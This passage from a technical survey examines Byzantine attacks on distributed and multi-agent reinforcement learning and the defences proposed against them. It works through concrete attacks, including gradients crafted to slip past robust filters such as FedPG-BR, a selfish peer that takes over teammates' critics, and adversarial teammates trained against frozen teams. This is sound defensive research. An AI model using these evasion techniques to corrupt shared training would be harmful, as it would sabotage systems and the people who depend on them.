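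The proof is simple arithmetic. Suppose five workers each propose a change to one parameter, and the four honest ones propose 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which add up to 4.4. To make the average −3, the fifth worker needs a total of −15, so it proposes −19.4. It can reach any other target the same way. Unequal weights don't prevent this if none of them is zero. The attacker must know the other proposals to hit a target exactly, and Blanchard and colleagues assume it does, but it can spoil the average without knowing them.

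The median is much harder to move. The median of −19.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 is 1.0, and if the fifth worker had proposed a million instead of −19.4, it would have been 1.1. No proposal from that worker could move the median outside this range. As long as more than half of the workers are honest, the median always lies between the lowest and the highest honest proposal.

But a policy has thousands of parameters, and there is more than one way to extend the median to long lists of numbers. The coordinate-wise median, which *Fall of Empires* (2019) defines and credits to Yin and colleagues, takes the median of each parameter separately. The result may be a combination that no worker proposed. If three honest workers propose (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the policy does not move, whereas the average would move all three parameters.

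Blanchard and colleagues instead choose one of the proposed vectors and use it whole. Two attackers can together defeat the obvious rule for choosing it, which is to take the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. If five honest workers propose 1, one attacker proposes 595 and its accomplice proposes 100, the first attacker pulls the mean of the seven proposals to exactly 100, the accomplice's value. The squared distances from 100 to the other proposals total 294,030, compared with 362,637 from an honest proposal, so the server picks 100.

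Their solution, Krum, ignores the distant vectors. With n workers, of whom up to f may be Byzantine, the server scores each vector by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the vector with the lowest score. For the seven workers, each score covers three neighbours, so an honest proposal scores 0 and the accomplice's scores 29,403. In the example with five workers and one attacker, each score covers two neighbours. The server picks the proposal of 1.0, which scores 0.05, while 1.1 scores 0.10 and −19.4 scores about 824.

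Krum requires n to be larger than 2f + 2 and the honest estimates to be fairly accurate, because an attacker can hide among widely scattered honest vectors. For ten workers with three attackers, the formula in the proof requires the typical error of an honest estimate to be less than about a ninth of the length of the true gradient. This condition is hard to meet in reinforcement learning because returns vary a good deal from episode to episode, and quadrupling the batch size only halves the error.

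### One faulty worker in sixteen

Zhao, Peña Queralta and colleagues (2020), in *Ubiquitous Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge*, measured how much corruption a shared policy can tolerate without any defence. Sixteen workers played separate copies of an Atari game, either Pong or Breakout, with the video image as input. They trained with A2C, an actor-critic method in which the server waits for all workers before it updates the policy. Each worker played 5 steps between updates, so each update used 80 steps. Training lasted 10 million steps, or 125,000 updates. A faulty worker took the opposite action to the one the policy chose. In Pong, for example, it took action 3 when the policy chose action 2.

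In Pong, one worker that was always wrong (6.25% of the total) stopped the policy from improving at all. The experimenters then gradually reduced the corruption by making the worker err only in some updates, and only in some steps of those updates. They also spread the same amount of corruption over two or four workers.

| Wrong actions, as a share of one worker's actions | Share of all 16 workers' actions | Pong | Breakout |
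|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.25% | No improvement | Not reported |
| 20% | 1.25% | Does not converge | Not reported |
| 10% | 0.63% | Converges, slightly unstable | Does not converge |
| 5% | 0.31% | Close to the clean run | Not discussed |
| 2.5% | 0.16% | Not reported | Acceptable but unstable |

The second column is not in the paper, and it changes the meaning of the results. The paper's percentages appear to be shares of one worker's actions, although the results section refers only to "20% of byzantine actions", which sounds like a fifth of all the experience that reaches the server. A figure caption describes one worker that errs in half the steps of one update in ten as "5% of the total". That is 5% of the worker's own actions but only 0.31% of the pooled actions, because there are sixteen workers. The introduction also refers to a single agent with 2.5% "of its actions" wrong.

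The wording is ambiguous, but the percentages hardly make sense as shares of all workers' actions. One worker in sixteen cannot supply more than 6.25% of all actions, so it could not have corrupted 10% or 20% of them. Under that reading, Pong would also have survived 10% corruption but failed at 6.25%. When several workers are faulty, the first column gives the sum of their individual percentages. Two workers with 5% each count as 10%, which is again 0.63% of the pool.

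If this reading is right, Breakout failed at an effective share of about 0.6%, which is one wrong action in every 160, or about 62,500 over all of training. When a single worker caused the failure, four out of five updates contained no wrong actions.

The evidence for this striking result is thin. Zhao and colleagues describe no repeated runs with different seeds, and they judge convergence by looking at learning curves. Tanaka and Mahmood's pendulum experiment showed that many training runs can fail with no attacker present, so a failed run at 0.6% and a successful one at 0.16% may differ by luck. Luck may also explain the results behind their conclusion that the total amount of corruption matters most, not how many workers it comes from. Zhao and colleagues also describe no separate test of the finished policy without the faulty worker. The paper's closing section does not fill these gaps,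 because it describes a different experiment, in which simulated robot arms with inaccurate sensors and motors learn to reach an object.

Mislabelled experience may explain the damage. If the policy chooses "up" but the faulty worker moves down and loses the point, the record may still contain "up". The update would then make the right action less likely. Zhao and colleagues do not test this or state whether the record contains the chosen action or the one carried out.

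Mislabelling alone should not stop learning if all workers have equal influence. If one of sixteen workers sends a reversed contribution and the other fifteen are honest, 14/16, or 87.5%, of the honest update remains. In A2C, however, a step's influence depends on its advantage, which is the reward plus the critic's value for the next state minus its value for the current one. A worker whose results match the critic's predictions has an advantage near zero and barely changes the policy, while one that keeps losing points it should have won may produce large advantages. The losing worker also distorts the critic that all the others use.

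### A filter for policy gradients

Federated reinforcement learning has the same structure, but the workers send only gradients to the server and keep their raw experience local. Hospitals, for instance, could train a common treatment policy without sharing patient records. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021) designed FedPG-BR, a defence for this setting, in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*.

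Its server keeps the gradients that are close to each other. It first averages those within a set distance of more than half of all gradients, and takes the received gradient closest to this average as a reference. It then averages every gradient close enough to the reference. If too few gradients pass, it repeats the procedure with a larger distance. A malicious gradient can still pass, but only if it is within 3σ of the true gradient, where σ is the largest error an honest estimate can have. The server then refines the policy with episodes it runs itself, which no worker can corrupt.

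Fan and colleagues prove a bound on how many episodes each worker has to play before learning settles. Leaving out constants, it is

1 / (ε^(5/3) K^(2/3)) + α^(4/3) / ε^(5/3)

where K is the number of workers, α is the malicious share, which must be below one half, and ε is the precision required. The first term falls as more workers join, but the second does not depend on K. For ten workers with three attackers, the terms are about 0.22 and 0.20, in units of 1/ε^(5/3). For a hundred workers with thirty attackers, the first drops to 0.05 and the second stays at 0.20. The missing constants make these figures only a rough guide, but they show that adding workers eventually stops helping if the same fraction of them is malicious.

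In the experiments, three workers out of ten were Byzantine. They used one of these attacks:

- Random noise: the attackers send random vectors.
- Random action: they ignore the policy and act at random, then send the resulting gradients.
- Sign flipping: they compute the correct gradient and send it multiplied by −2.5.

The factor of −2.5 is just large enough for three attackers among ten workers to reverse an undefended learner's average gradient. If all honest gradients equal g, the average is (7 − 7.5)g/10, or −0.05g, so the policy moves slightly backwards. With only two attackers, the average would be 0.3g, and the policy would still improve, but more slowly.

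Fan and colleagues compared FedPG-BR with federated versions of two standard algorithms, GPOMDP and SVRPG, that average the gradients. They ran everything with ten seeds and tested the server's policy on ten episodes after each update. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, both undefended versions did worse under every attack than a single worker learning alone, and random actions stopped them from converging. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, sign flipping also stopped them from converging. FedPG-BR learned about as well with three attackers as with ten honest workers, but the results appear only as curves, without an exact figure for the remaining loss.

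A single worker is an easy baseline to beat. The absent-agent baseline for this experiment would be seven honest workers, who should learn faster than one. If an undefended group does worse than one worker, its three faulty members have done more harm than their absence would have, and each honest worker would have learned better alone.

Fan and colleagues also tested attacks designed to evade their own filter. In one, the three attackers knew exactly how the filter worked, estimated the true gradient and σ from their own data, and sent a vector that should lie just inside the 3σ limit. In another, they shifted the average by amounts small enough to pass as normal variation between workers. FedPG-BR's performance dropped little in either case, and it still clearly beat the single worker.

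### Doing without the server

Every worker in these schemes has to trust the server. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues, 2024) removes the server. Each worker sends its gradient to all the others, not only to its neighbours as in consensus learning, then filters the gradients it receives and updates its own copy of the policy.

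Without a server, a Byzantine worker can send different gradients to different recipients. The honest workers' policies then drift apart, so the workers compute gradients for different policies. To limit this drift, DecByzPG adds an agreement procedure after each update. The workers exchange parameters over several rounds, and each round at least halves the largest remaining difference between the honest policies covered by the guarantee. Ten rounds reduce it by a factor of at least a thousand.

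Without a trusted server, the guarantee requires a malicious share below a quarter, whereas Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues' method with a trusted server tolerates any share below a half. If the malicious share stays constant as the group grows, the bound on the number of episodes per worker is of the same order as for a single worker using an ordinary policy-gradient method, so the theory does not guarantee that a larger group learns faster. It does guarantee this if the number of attackers stays constant while the group grows.

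The experiments had three attackers among thirteen workers (23%), the most that the guarantee allows for a group of this size. One attack used random actions and another sent large random noise. In a third, called AvgZero, the attackers chose their gradients so that the average of all thirteen would be close to zero. If the ten honest workers each send g, each attacker must send about −3.3g. This attack stops the policy where it is instead of pushing it in a bad direction.

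On CartPole, noise and AvgZero badly damaged a version that only averaged gradients, while random actions had almost no effect. On the harder LunarLander task, random actions were enough to make that version fail. The average return of DecByzPG's honest workers over ten runs came close to the unattacked version's in every case and was higher than a single worker's.

Fan and colleagues found that random actions stopped two undefended learners from converging on CartPole, but Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues later found that such actions barely disturbed another. The damage therefore depends on more than the task. The share of attackers was 30% in one experiment and 23% in the other, and the learning algorithms also differed, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

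### A geometric median

Cao and Lai's *MMPG*, an undated paper whose latest references are from 2022, uses a simpler defence. A central server takes the geometric median of the gradients, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This point need not be one of the proposed gradients, as Krum's choice must be, and it is computed from whole gradients instead of one coordinate at a time, as the coordinate-wise median is.

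The geometric median can tolerate any malicious share below one half, but the protection gets weaker as the share approaches that limit. Cao and Lai rely on a known result for the case where a fraction 1 − β of the vectors lie within a distance r of some point. The geometric median then lies within

2(1 − β) r / (1 − 2β)

of that point. When 20% of the vectors may be anywhere, the limit is about 2.7r. At 40% it is 6r, and as the fraction approaches 50% it grows without bound.

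Cao and Lai tested the method on Cooperative Navigation, in which five agents each have to reach a different landmark. The agents share an environment, but the two attackers (40% of the group) corrupted only the gradients they sent, either by reversing them or by replacing them with random ones. Cao and Lai report that ordinary GPOMDP did not work under either attack, while the median-based version kept learning and earned a higher average reward.

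The paper gives only two plots and describes no clean run, so it is hard to tell how much damage remained. The failure under reversed gradients is somewhat surprising. If all five agents had the same gradient g, three honest agents and two reversed ones would leave an average of g/5, which is small but points in the right direction. But here each agent has its own reward, so even honest gradients can differ a good deal. Their sum may then be small enough for two reversed gradients to outweigh it. Separate rewards also complicate the defence, because the median of several honest gradients can differ from their average even without an attack.

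### An attack on the direction of the update

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) presents an attack that broke FedPG-BR four years after it was introduced. Earlier attacks on robust averaging tried to move the combined update as far as possible from its honest value, which is not necessarily the most harmful change. If the honest update is (1, 0) and an attack changes it to (3, 0), the update has moved a distance of 2, but the policy still moves in the right direction. Changing the update to (0, 1) moves it only 1.4 but removes all progress in the original direction.

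Their Normalized attack therefore maximises the angle between the two updates. If u is the combined update without the attack and v is the one with it, the attackers try to maximise

‖ u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖ ‖

Dividing each update by its length leaves only its direction. The expression is 0 when the directions agree and 2 when they are opposite. The attackers start from the honest direction and add a push against the average gradient. They adjust the size of the push by trial and error until the angle stops growing, and then adjust the length of the malicious gradient in the same way. Each round moves the policy slightly in the wrong direction, and over many rounds it converges to a poor solution.

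Nine of the thirty workers were malicious, the same 30% that Fan and colleagues had used. On CartPole, attackers with access to every worker's gradient cut the return of FedPG-BR from 500 to 101.4, a loss of about 80%. Attackers with access to only their own gradients and the server's rule cut it to 242.6, a loss of about half. On LunarLander, the return of a learner protected by the coordinate-wise median fell from 219.3 to −33.3. The older attacks had little effect on FedPG-BR. Each return is an average over only ten episodes with a trained policy.

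Fan and colleagues had already tested FedPG-BR against attackers with full knowledge of its filter and found only slight damage. FedPG-BR had looked safe because those attackers were too weak. They followed a formula that its designers expected to be effective, whereas the new attackers searched for the most harmful gradient in each round.

As a defence, Fang and colleagues divide the workers into five groups that each train their own policy. After training, the system chooses each action by majority vote among the five policies, or by taking the geometric median of their choices when actions are continuous. With FedPG-BR inside each group, the return on CartPole under attack rose back to 500. On Inverted Pendulum, where random actions had reduced a learner with trimming to 152.7, the ensemble scored 1,000, the same as plain averaging without an attack. The ensemble also still performed well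 on CartPole when 40% of the workers were malicious. However, each policy learns from only about six workers instead of thirty, which loses part of the benefit of pooling experience.

The proof covers far fewer attackers than the experiments. It assumes that one malicious worker can take over its group's policy. If all five policies would otherwise have chosen the same action, the vote still selects that action when two of them are compromised, so the guarantee holds for at most two malicious workers out of thirty, or 6.7%. At 30%, there are nine malicious workers, and they could be present in all five groups. The good results at 30% and 40% must therefore depend partly on the filters inside the groups, and the ensemble remained vulnerable when the groups used plain averaging instead.

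## One peer that ignores its neighbours, and the attempts to filter it out, 2018 to 2026

Faulty workers damage a shared policy, but in consensus learning each agent keeps its own policy, and the harm spreads through the estimates that neighbours average. One peer can take over the whole team's learning by sending out its own estimates and ignoring everyone else's.

### How agents learn by consensus

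Zhang and colleagues published the consensus actor-critic algorithm in 2018, and Figura and colleagues use a version of it in their paper on attacks. Every agent sees the full state and everyone's actions, but only its own reward. It keeps three sets of parameters: θ for its policy, v for a critic V that estimates the team's return, and λ for a reward model R that estimates the team's average reward. In each round, agent i goes through these steps:

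1. It acts, then observes the new state s′ and its private reward rᵢ.
2. It corrects its reward model and its critic, using its own reward:
   λ̃ᵢ = λᵢ + α (rᵢ − R) ∇R
   ṽᵢ = vᵢ + α (rᵢ + γV(s′) − V(s)) ∇V(s)
3. It updates its policy, using the estimated team reward R in place of its own reward:
   θᵢ ← θᵢ + β (R + γV(s′) − V(s)) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s)
4. It sends λ̃ᵢ and ṽᵢ to its neighbours.
5. It averages the parameters it holds and those it has received, with weights cᵢⱼ that add up to 1:
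   vᵢ ← Σⱼ cᵢⱼ ṽⱼ, and likewise for λᵢ

The policy update in step 3 relies on the averages from the round before.

Suppose three agents share an environment with a single state and earn rewards of 0, 5 and 10 at every time step. Step 2 moves each agent's reward model towards its own reward, and step 5 pulls the models back together. With equal weights and a small learning rate, all three models end up near 5, the true team average, without any agent having to reveal its reward. The policy's learning rate β shrinks faster than α, so the critics can settle before the policies change much.

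### A peer that skips the averaging

The attacker in the 2021 paper follows the same algorithm but leaves out step 5. It learns from its own reward, sends its parameters to its neighbours, and ignores what they send back. It sends the same values to every neighbour, so it is a milder adversary than the general who sends conflicting messages.

Suppose five agents all hear each other and give every value a weight of 1/5. Leave the local updates aside for now, and let a be the attacker's value for some parameter and h the average of the four honest agents. After one round of averaging, every honest agent holds

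h′ = (4h + a) / 5

and its distance from the attacker is

a − h′ = 0.8 (a − h)

The gap shrinks by a factor of 0.8 in every round. After ten rounds it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its original size. The attacker never moves, so the honest agents close the gap alone. This happens to every parameter, so the honest critics become near copies of a critic that learned from the attacker's reward alone. Step 3 then makes each honest agent favour actions that raise the attacker's return.

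In a team of N agents, the gap is multiplied by (N − 1)/N each round. With one attacker among a hundred agents, it shrinks by 1% a round and falls to 11% of its original size after about 222 rounds. Training usually lasts many thousands of rounds, so on this calculation a small malicious share delays the takeover but does not prevent it.

The local updates work against the attacker, however, because in each round they pull the honest agents back towards their own rewards. In a world with one state, where the reward model is a single number, the honest agents settle at

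h = [(N − 1) α m + a] / [(N − 1) α + 1]

where m is the average honest reward. With five agents and a learning rate of 0.01, the attacker's value has a weight of about 96%. With a hundred agents its weight is about 50%, and with a thousand about 9%. If α shrinks towards zero, the weight rises to 100% whatever the size of the team. With a constant learning rate, then, the malicious share matters a good deal. But the attacker may also invent its own reward, and a weight of 9% on a very large false number can still ruin an estimate.

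The theorem covers the case in which the learning rates shrink. Figura and colleagues prove that, for fixed policies, every agent's critic and reward model converge with probability one to the values that best fit the attacker's reward. The policies then converge to a point that locally maximises the attacker's objective, as far as the approximate critic can represent it. The proof assumes:

- exactly one attacker, with a well-defined and bounded reward
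- a communication network that is connected on average
- linear critics and reward models that use the same features for all agents
- policies that give every action some probability, so that every state stays reachable
- learning rates that shrink towards zero, with the policy's rate shrinking faster

The attack does not require hostile intent. The attacker is selfish, and its reward does not depend on how badly the others do. An agent whose receiver had failed but whose transmitter still worked would have the same effect, because it could not average in the others' values.

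### Five agents on a grid

In the experiment on the six-by-six grid, all five agents communicated with each other and used equal weights. They trained for 200 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The grid has about 60.5 million states, so the policies, critics and reward models were neural networks with two hidden layers, which the theorem does not cover. All five agents reached their target cells in the clean run, but only the attacker did in the attacked run. The honest agents' reward model still converged under attack, though more slowly, so checking only for convergence would have revealed very little.

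The others probably failed because, in this task, an agent that serves the attacker's reward has a reason to keep out of the attacker's way but no reason to go to its own target. The honest agents thus lost their guidance but did not learn to do anything harmful.

Figura and colleagues did not test the honest agents after removing the attacker. However, the honest agents never needed the attacker's help in this task, and its physical presence could reduce their return only through collisions. Most of their lost return must therefore come from the policies they had learned, and they would probably still miss their targets if the attacker left. This makes the experiment better evidence of a lasting policy change than most attacks by teammates, where the effect of losing a teammate's help is mixed with the effect of changed learning. It is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because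 the paper shows results only as curves and single pictures and does not report repeated runs. The malicious share was 20%, and the formula above suggests that a much smaller share could have much less influence at a constant learning rate.

### Trimming

The obvious defence is trimming, which discards extreme values. Each agent sorts the values it has for a parameter, drops the H highest and the H lowest, and averages the rest. H is the largest number of Byzantine agents expected in the team.

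Suppose four honest agents hold 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the attacker sends 100. The plain average is 22.8. With H = 1, trimming discards the highest and lowest values, 100 and 2, and leaves an average of 4, close to the honest average of 3.5. The error of 0.5 arises because trimming also discards the honest 2, and it would be the same for any attack value above 5.

An attacker can also send a value inside the honest range, such as 4.9. Trimming then discards 2 and 5, keeps the false value, and gives 3.97. The error is almost as large as before, and the attacker's message looks normal. In both cases the spread of the honest values limits the damage. If the honest agents all held the same value, one attacker could not move the trimmed average.

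In consensus learning, the private rewards pull the honest values apart again in every round, so the attacker can repeat the same push for as long as training lasts. If the honest agents' rewards are 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the attacker always sends a very high value, the estimate settles at 4 instead of 3.5.

The damage can be worse when a model has several parameters. In their paper on resilient learning, Figura and colleagues give an example with three honest agents and two equally likely states. In state 0 the agents earn 1, 2 and 3, and in state 1 they earn −3, −2 and −1. The agents fit a straight line to the team average, which is 2 in state 0 and −2 in state 1, so the intercept should be 2 and the slope −4. The attacker sends an intercept of 5 and a slope of −10 in every round.

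Trimming always removes both false numbers, since they lie outside the honest range. But it also removes the lowest honest intercept along with the 5, and the highest honest slope along with the −10. The remaining intercepts come from agents with high rewards, and the remaining slopes come from agents with low rewards.

Visits to state 1 adjust the slope until the estimate there matches the average of the two lower rewards, −2.5. They also adjust the intercept, but using the two higher rewards, which average −1.5, so each visit pushes the intercept up in proportion to an error of 1. Visits to state 0 pull the intercept towards 2.5, the average of the two higher rewards there. The intercept settles at 3.5, where the downward pull from state 0 balances the upward push from state 1.

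The team now estimates a reward of 3.5 in state 0, where the true average is 2 and no honest agent earns more than 3. Every number in the averages came from an honest agent, but the resulting line doesn't match any agent's reward. The simulation by Figura and colleagues also shows an estimate above the highest reward any honest agent earns.

### Reducing each message to one number

To close this gap, the same paper introduces a projection method. It uses the fact that an honest message contains less information than its length suggests. When critics are linear, a local update moves the parameters in the direction of φ, the list of features that describes the current state. All agents share these features, so the only thing that differs between two agents with the same starting parameters is how far they move, which depends on how wrong each one's estimate was. The receiver can recover this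 estimation error from its neighbour's parameters:

εᵢⱼ = φ · (ṽⱼ − vᵢ) / (α ‖φ‖²)

The agent then trims these errors, averages the rest, and moves its own parameters in the direction of φ by that average. An attacker can propose only one number per update, however long the vector it sends, and it can no longer raise one parameter while lowering another. In the example with two states, if the agents discard one error at each end, the estimate in state 0 settles at 2.5, which is inside the range of honest rewards. The actual rule discards a little less, because an agent never removes an error that is less extreme than its own.

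The method works only on a network with enough links. Figura and colleagues require the network to be (2H + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one contains an agent with 2H + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. That agent can discard up to 2H of those neighbours' values and still have one left, so the two groups cannot both be cut off from outside values.

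With H = 1, some agent in one of the groups needs three outside neighbours. A fully connected team of n agents is n/2-robust, rounded up, so a team of five just meets this condition, and a team of a hundred could tolerate 24 attackers. But a ring of a thousand agents, each with two neighbours, cannot tolerate even one attacker, although that is only 0.1% of the team. In a sparse network, an agent's protection therefore depends on its neighbourhood, not on the malicious share of the whole team.

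Under this condition, and with at most H Byzantine agents in the network, the honest agents' critics and reward models converge to a bounded neighbourhood of the values that fit the average honest reward. If the attackers' policies also eventually stop changing, the honest agents' policies converge to a neighbourhood of a local optimum. That optimum is the best response to the attackers' policies, and it may be much worse than the optimum without attackers.

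The neighbourhood grows with the differences between honest rewards. When all honest agents receive the same reward, it shrinks to a point, and false messages cannot do lasting harm to the estimates. Even when no attacker is present, trimming discards honest values, and the estimates are still guaranteed only to reach a neighbourhood.

### Testing the projection method

Figura and colleagues tested a neural-network version of the method on a similar grid task with five agents, this time for 10,000 episodes of 20 steps. Neural networks learn their own features, which differ between agents, so this version uses projection only for the last layer and ordinary trimming for the hidden layers. The convergence proof does not cover it. They ran four scenarios with five seeds each, once without trimming (H = 0) and once with H = 1:

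| Behaviour of the fifth agent | Honest agents without trimming | Honest agents with H = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Near-optimal | Near-optimal |
| Greedy: sends its estimates but receives none | Serve the greedy agent's goal | Succeed |
| Faulty: always sends the same parameters | Do badly | Succeed |
| Strategic: sends estimates that reward the honest agents' losses | Learn to lower their own return | Near-optimal |

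The strategic agent is destructive, not just selfish. It trains the critic it shares with the others on the negative of the honest agents' average reward, and keeps a second, private critic for its own behaviour. Without trimming, the honest agents learned to work against themselves. With trimming at H = 1, they learned near-optimal policies, and in the cooperative scenario trimming barely reduced their performance.

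These results show that some filter is needed, but they give little evidence about which one. The experiment does not compare projection with plain trimming, so the case for projection rests on the proof and the small two-state example. The strategic agent knows the honest agents' rewards, but it does not search for messages that would get through the filter. FedPG-BR withstood attacks like this for four years before Fang and colleagues found an attack that broke it.

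### When rewards differ, exact recovery is impossible

Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* that no algorithm can, in general, recover the exact honest average. A better filter therefore cannot always turn a guarantee of landing near that average into a guarantee of reaching it. The attacker in their proof never sends a false value.

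Four agents have constant rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the honest ones try to estimate the average reward of the honest agents. If agent 1 is Byzantine but follows the algorithm perfectly, as if 1 were its true reward, the correct answer is the average of 2, 3 and 4, which is 3. If agent 4 is the Byzantine one instead and also follows the algorithm perfectly, the correct answer is the average of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2. Agents 2 and 3 are honest in both cases and receive the same messages, so they must reach the same estimate, which is wrong in at least one case.

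A weaker goal is a weighted average in which some honest agents count more than others. Hairi and colleagues show that if up to f agents may be Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee positive weight to more than h − f of the h honest agents. Suppose agents 1 to 4 report rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 4, and one of them may be Byzantine. The answer must lie between 1 and 2 if agent 4 is Byzantine, and between 2 and 4 if agent 1 is. Agents 2 and 3 cannot tell these cases apart, so they must answer 2. If agent 4 is the Byzantine one, the honest rewards are 1, 2 and 2, and their weighted average can equal 2 only if agent 1 has zero weight.

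Both results hold even when every agent can talk to every other, but they don't show that the error has to be large. In the first construction, the two correct answers differ by the gap between the highest and lowest reward divided by N − 1. With a hundred agents and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is about 0.01. The unavoidable error in this example shrinks with the malicious share. The error matters most when one honest agent has information that nobody else has. If only one robot can detect that a bridge is unsafe, its reports look just like a liar's, and a filter may well discard them.

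Choosing a single agent's parameters makes this problem worse. Krum is a medoid-based method, and a medoid is the member of a group with the smallest total distance to the others. If the honest estimates are 1, 2 and 9, their average is 4, but the medoid is 2. The team could agree perfectly on 2 and ignore most of what the third agent knows. This loss is minor when workers all estimate the same gradient, but when agents have different private rewards, choosing one agent's parameters can leave out the rest of the team.

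The experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. Ten agents, two of them malicious, estimated the value of a fixed random policy in Spread, a particle-world task in which agents must cover landmarks. Hairi and colleagues compared several filters under three attacks, repeating each experiment ten times. In their version of Krum, every agent applied the filter to the parameters it received. The honest agents agreed closely with each other under all three attacks, but their value estimates were poor. With trimming, the error under attack was comparable to that of plain averaging without an attack.

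Only plain averaging was also tested without the attack, so the experiment does not show how much of Krum's error came from the attack rather than from Krum itself. The proof for trimming guarantees only that the honest agents end up agreeing, and it applies only to a critic with a single feature, while the experiment used 40. The policy was fixed, so the experiment measures only damage to value estimates.

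### Honest agents with corrupted links

Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, avoid the impossibility result by assuming a weaker adversary. All their agents are honest, and an attacker can only alter or drop messages on up to F links in each communication round. Every agent's rewards should therefore count, and exact recovery becomes possible.

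They argue that trimming introduces bias. Agent A may keep agent B's value while B discards A's, so some agents' rewards gain more influence than others'. Their method compares copies of each message instead of discarding extreme values. Agents send their values to their neighbours, then pass on what they received. An agent accepts a value attributed to agent k only if at least 3F + 1 identical copies arrive by different routes. In the first round, a corrupted link can give a false copy to the agent at each end, and in the second round another link can add a third copy. The attacker can therefore produce at most 3F false copies, one short of the threshold.

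To provide enough routes through the network, any two agents must have either no common neighbours or at least 6F + 1 (a direct link counts as one), and the pairs with enough common neighbours must connect the whole team. This condition is easy to check, in a number of operations that grows with the cube of the team size, whereas checking (2H + 1)-robustness is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large network. But the construction that Lee and Panagou use to meet the common-neighbour condition needs 42 of the 45 possible links to protect ten agents against one bad link.

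Their simulation used such a network. Ten robots had to complete six tasks in sequence, and the team chose a pair of robots for each task. The costs were random numbers between 0 and 50. The agents learned a table of estimated costs, with one entry for each task and pair, and these estimates also started between 0 and 50. In every communication round, the attacker picked one link at random and inserted the value 10,000.

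With the new filter, the agents learned to choose the same robots for all six tasks as in a clean run of ordinary consensus learning, whereas with trimming they learned to choose a different pair for four of the six. Such direct measurements of policy shift are rare in this literature. Each policy always makes the same choice for a given task, so the total variation distance between the trimming and clean-run policies is 1 for four tasks and 0 for two, or 0.67 on average. Lee and Panagou do not report how much the four changed choices hurt the team's performance, and they describe no repeated runs.

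The attack may have had little to do with the changed choices. Trimming alone might have led the agents to learn the wrong pairs, but no run tested it without an attacker. In each round, one bad link affects at most two of the ten agents. The other eight receive only true values, and trimming still discards some of them. Trimming also suits this task poorly, because only the robots chosen for a task bear its cost and the rest record a cost of zero. The agents that have observed the cost therefore tend to have the highest estimates, which trimming removes.

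Despite its size, the false value of 10,000 is not a demanding test of either filter. Under trimming, it has the same effect as any other value above the honest range. Its size doesn't matter for the method that counts copies either, because a single bad link can't produce four matching copies of any value. If the proof is correct and the program follows it, the attack has to fail, so the simulation is a useful check on the program but doesn't show what happens when the proof's assumptions don't hold. A harder test would corrupt two links in a network designed to tolerate one, or remove some of the 42 links. It could also attack the same link in every round instead of choosing one at random, which hits any given link only about once in 42 rounds.

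*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a second paper by Lee and Panagou (2026), extends the idea to the consensus actor-critic. Agents now pass on whole parameter vectors and accept the most common copy if it arrives often enough. Lee and Panagou prove that linear critics and reward models converge to the same limits as without an attack. The network condition is also easier to meet. Three common neighbours for every pair of agents, again counting a direct link, are enough to withstand one corrupted transmission, and an agent needs only two matching copies to accept a vector. The condition is easier partly because the attack budget is smaller, since it now covers both communication rounds together and counts single transmissions.

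Neither version would stop the selfish agent of 2021. That agent sends the same parameters to all its neighbours, who pass them on faithfully, so every copy matches and the filter accepts them. The other agents would then average in its values as before, moving closer to them each round until they had adopted its goal. Matching copies can show that a message arrived as its sender wrote it, but not that the sender took everyone else's reward into account.

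## Malicious teammates trained against a frozen team, 2019 to 2025

A message filter cannot stop a teammate from blocking a doorway or walking off in the middle of a battle. In 2019, researchers began to look for the most harmful ways a malicious teammate could act. They made the search easier by attacking only agents that had finished learning, so their experiments measure changes in the honest agents' behaviour and return, not in what those agents learn.

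### Turning the team into the attacker's environment

An experimenter first trains a team in the usual way and freezes every policy. The experimenter then replaces one agent's policy with a new one and trains it by reinforcement learning on the team's reward multiplied by −1. Because the teammates are frozen, the experimenter can treat their reactions as part of the rules of the new agent's environment.

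Write a for the attacker's action, b for the combined action of the honest agents, and π for their frozen policies. If T(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and R is the team reward, averaging over b gives

T_α(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

R_α(s, a) = −Σ_b π(b | s) R(s, a, b)

Because π never changes, these are fixed functions of the state and the attacker's own action, so the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. If the honest agents have memory, the state includes its contents.

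With finitely many states and actions, a worst attacker exists for the same reason that any such problem has a best policy. Let V(s) be the highest return, measured in the reversed reward, that the attacker can get from state s. It has to satisfy

V(s) = max over a of [R_α(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T_α(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

If two guesses for V differ by at most d, then applying the right-hand side to both gives results that differ by at most γd. Since γ is below 1, repeating this step makes all guesses converge to the same V. An attacker that always picks the maximising action does as much harm as any attacker can. The argument fails if the honest agents keep learning, because T_α and R_α then change with every update of π.

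A toy foraging game shows what such an attacker might learn. Two agents earn 3 points a round by lifting a heavy item together, and an honest agent on its own can earn 1 point from a light item. The honest agent's frozen policy is to join its partner whenever the partner stands next to the heavy item. An attacker that walks away cuts the return from 3 to 1. One that stands next to the heavy item but never lifts cuts it to 0, because the honest agent keeps coming over to wait. Losing a helper accounts for the first 2 points lost, and only the last point is active harm. This last point also depends on the policy being frozen, since an agent that was still learning would soon stop coming.

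### A robot that wins by falling over

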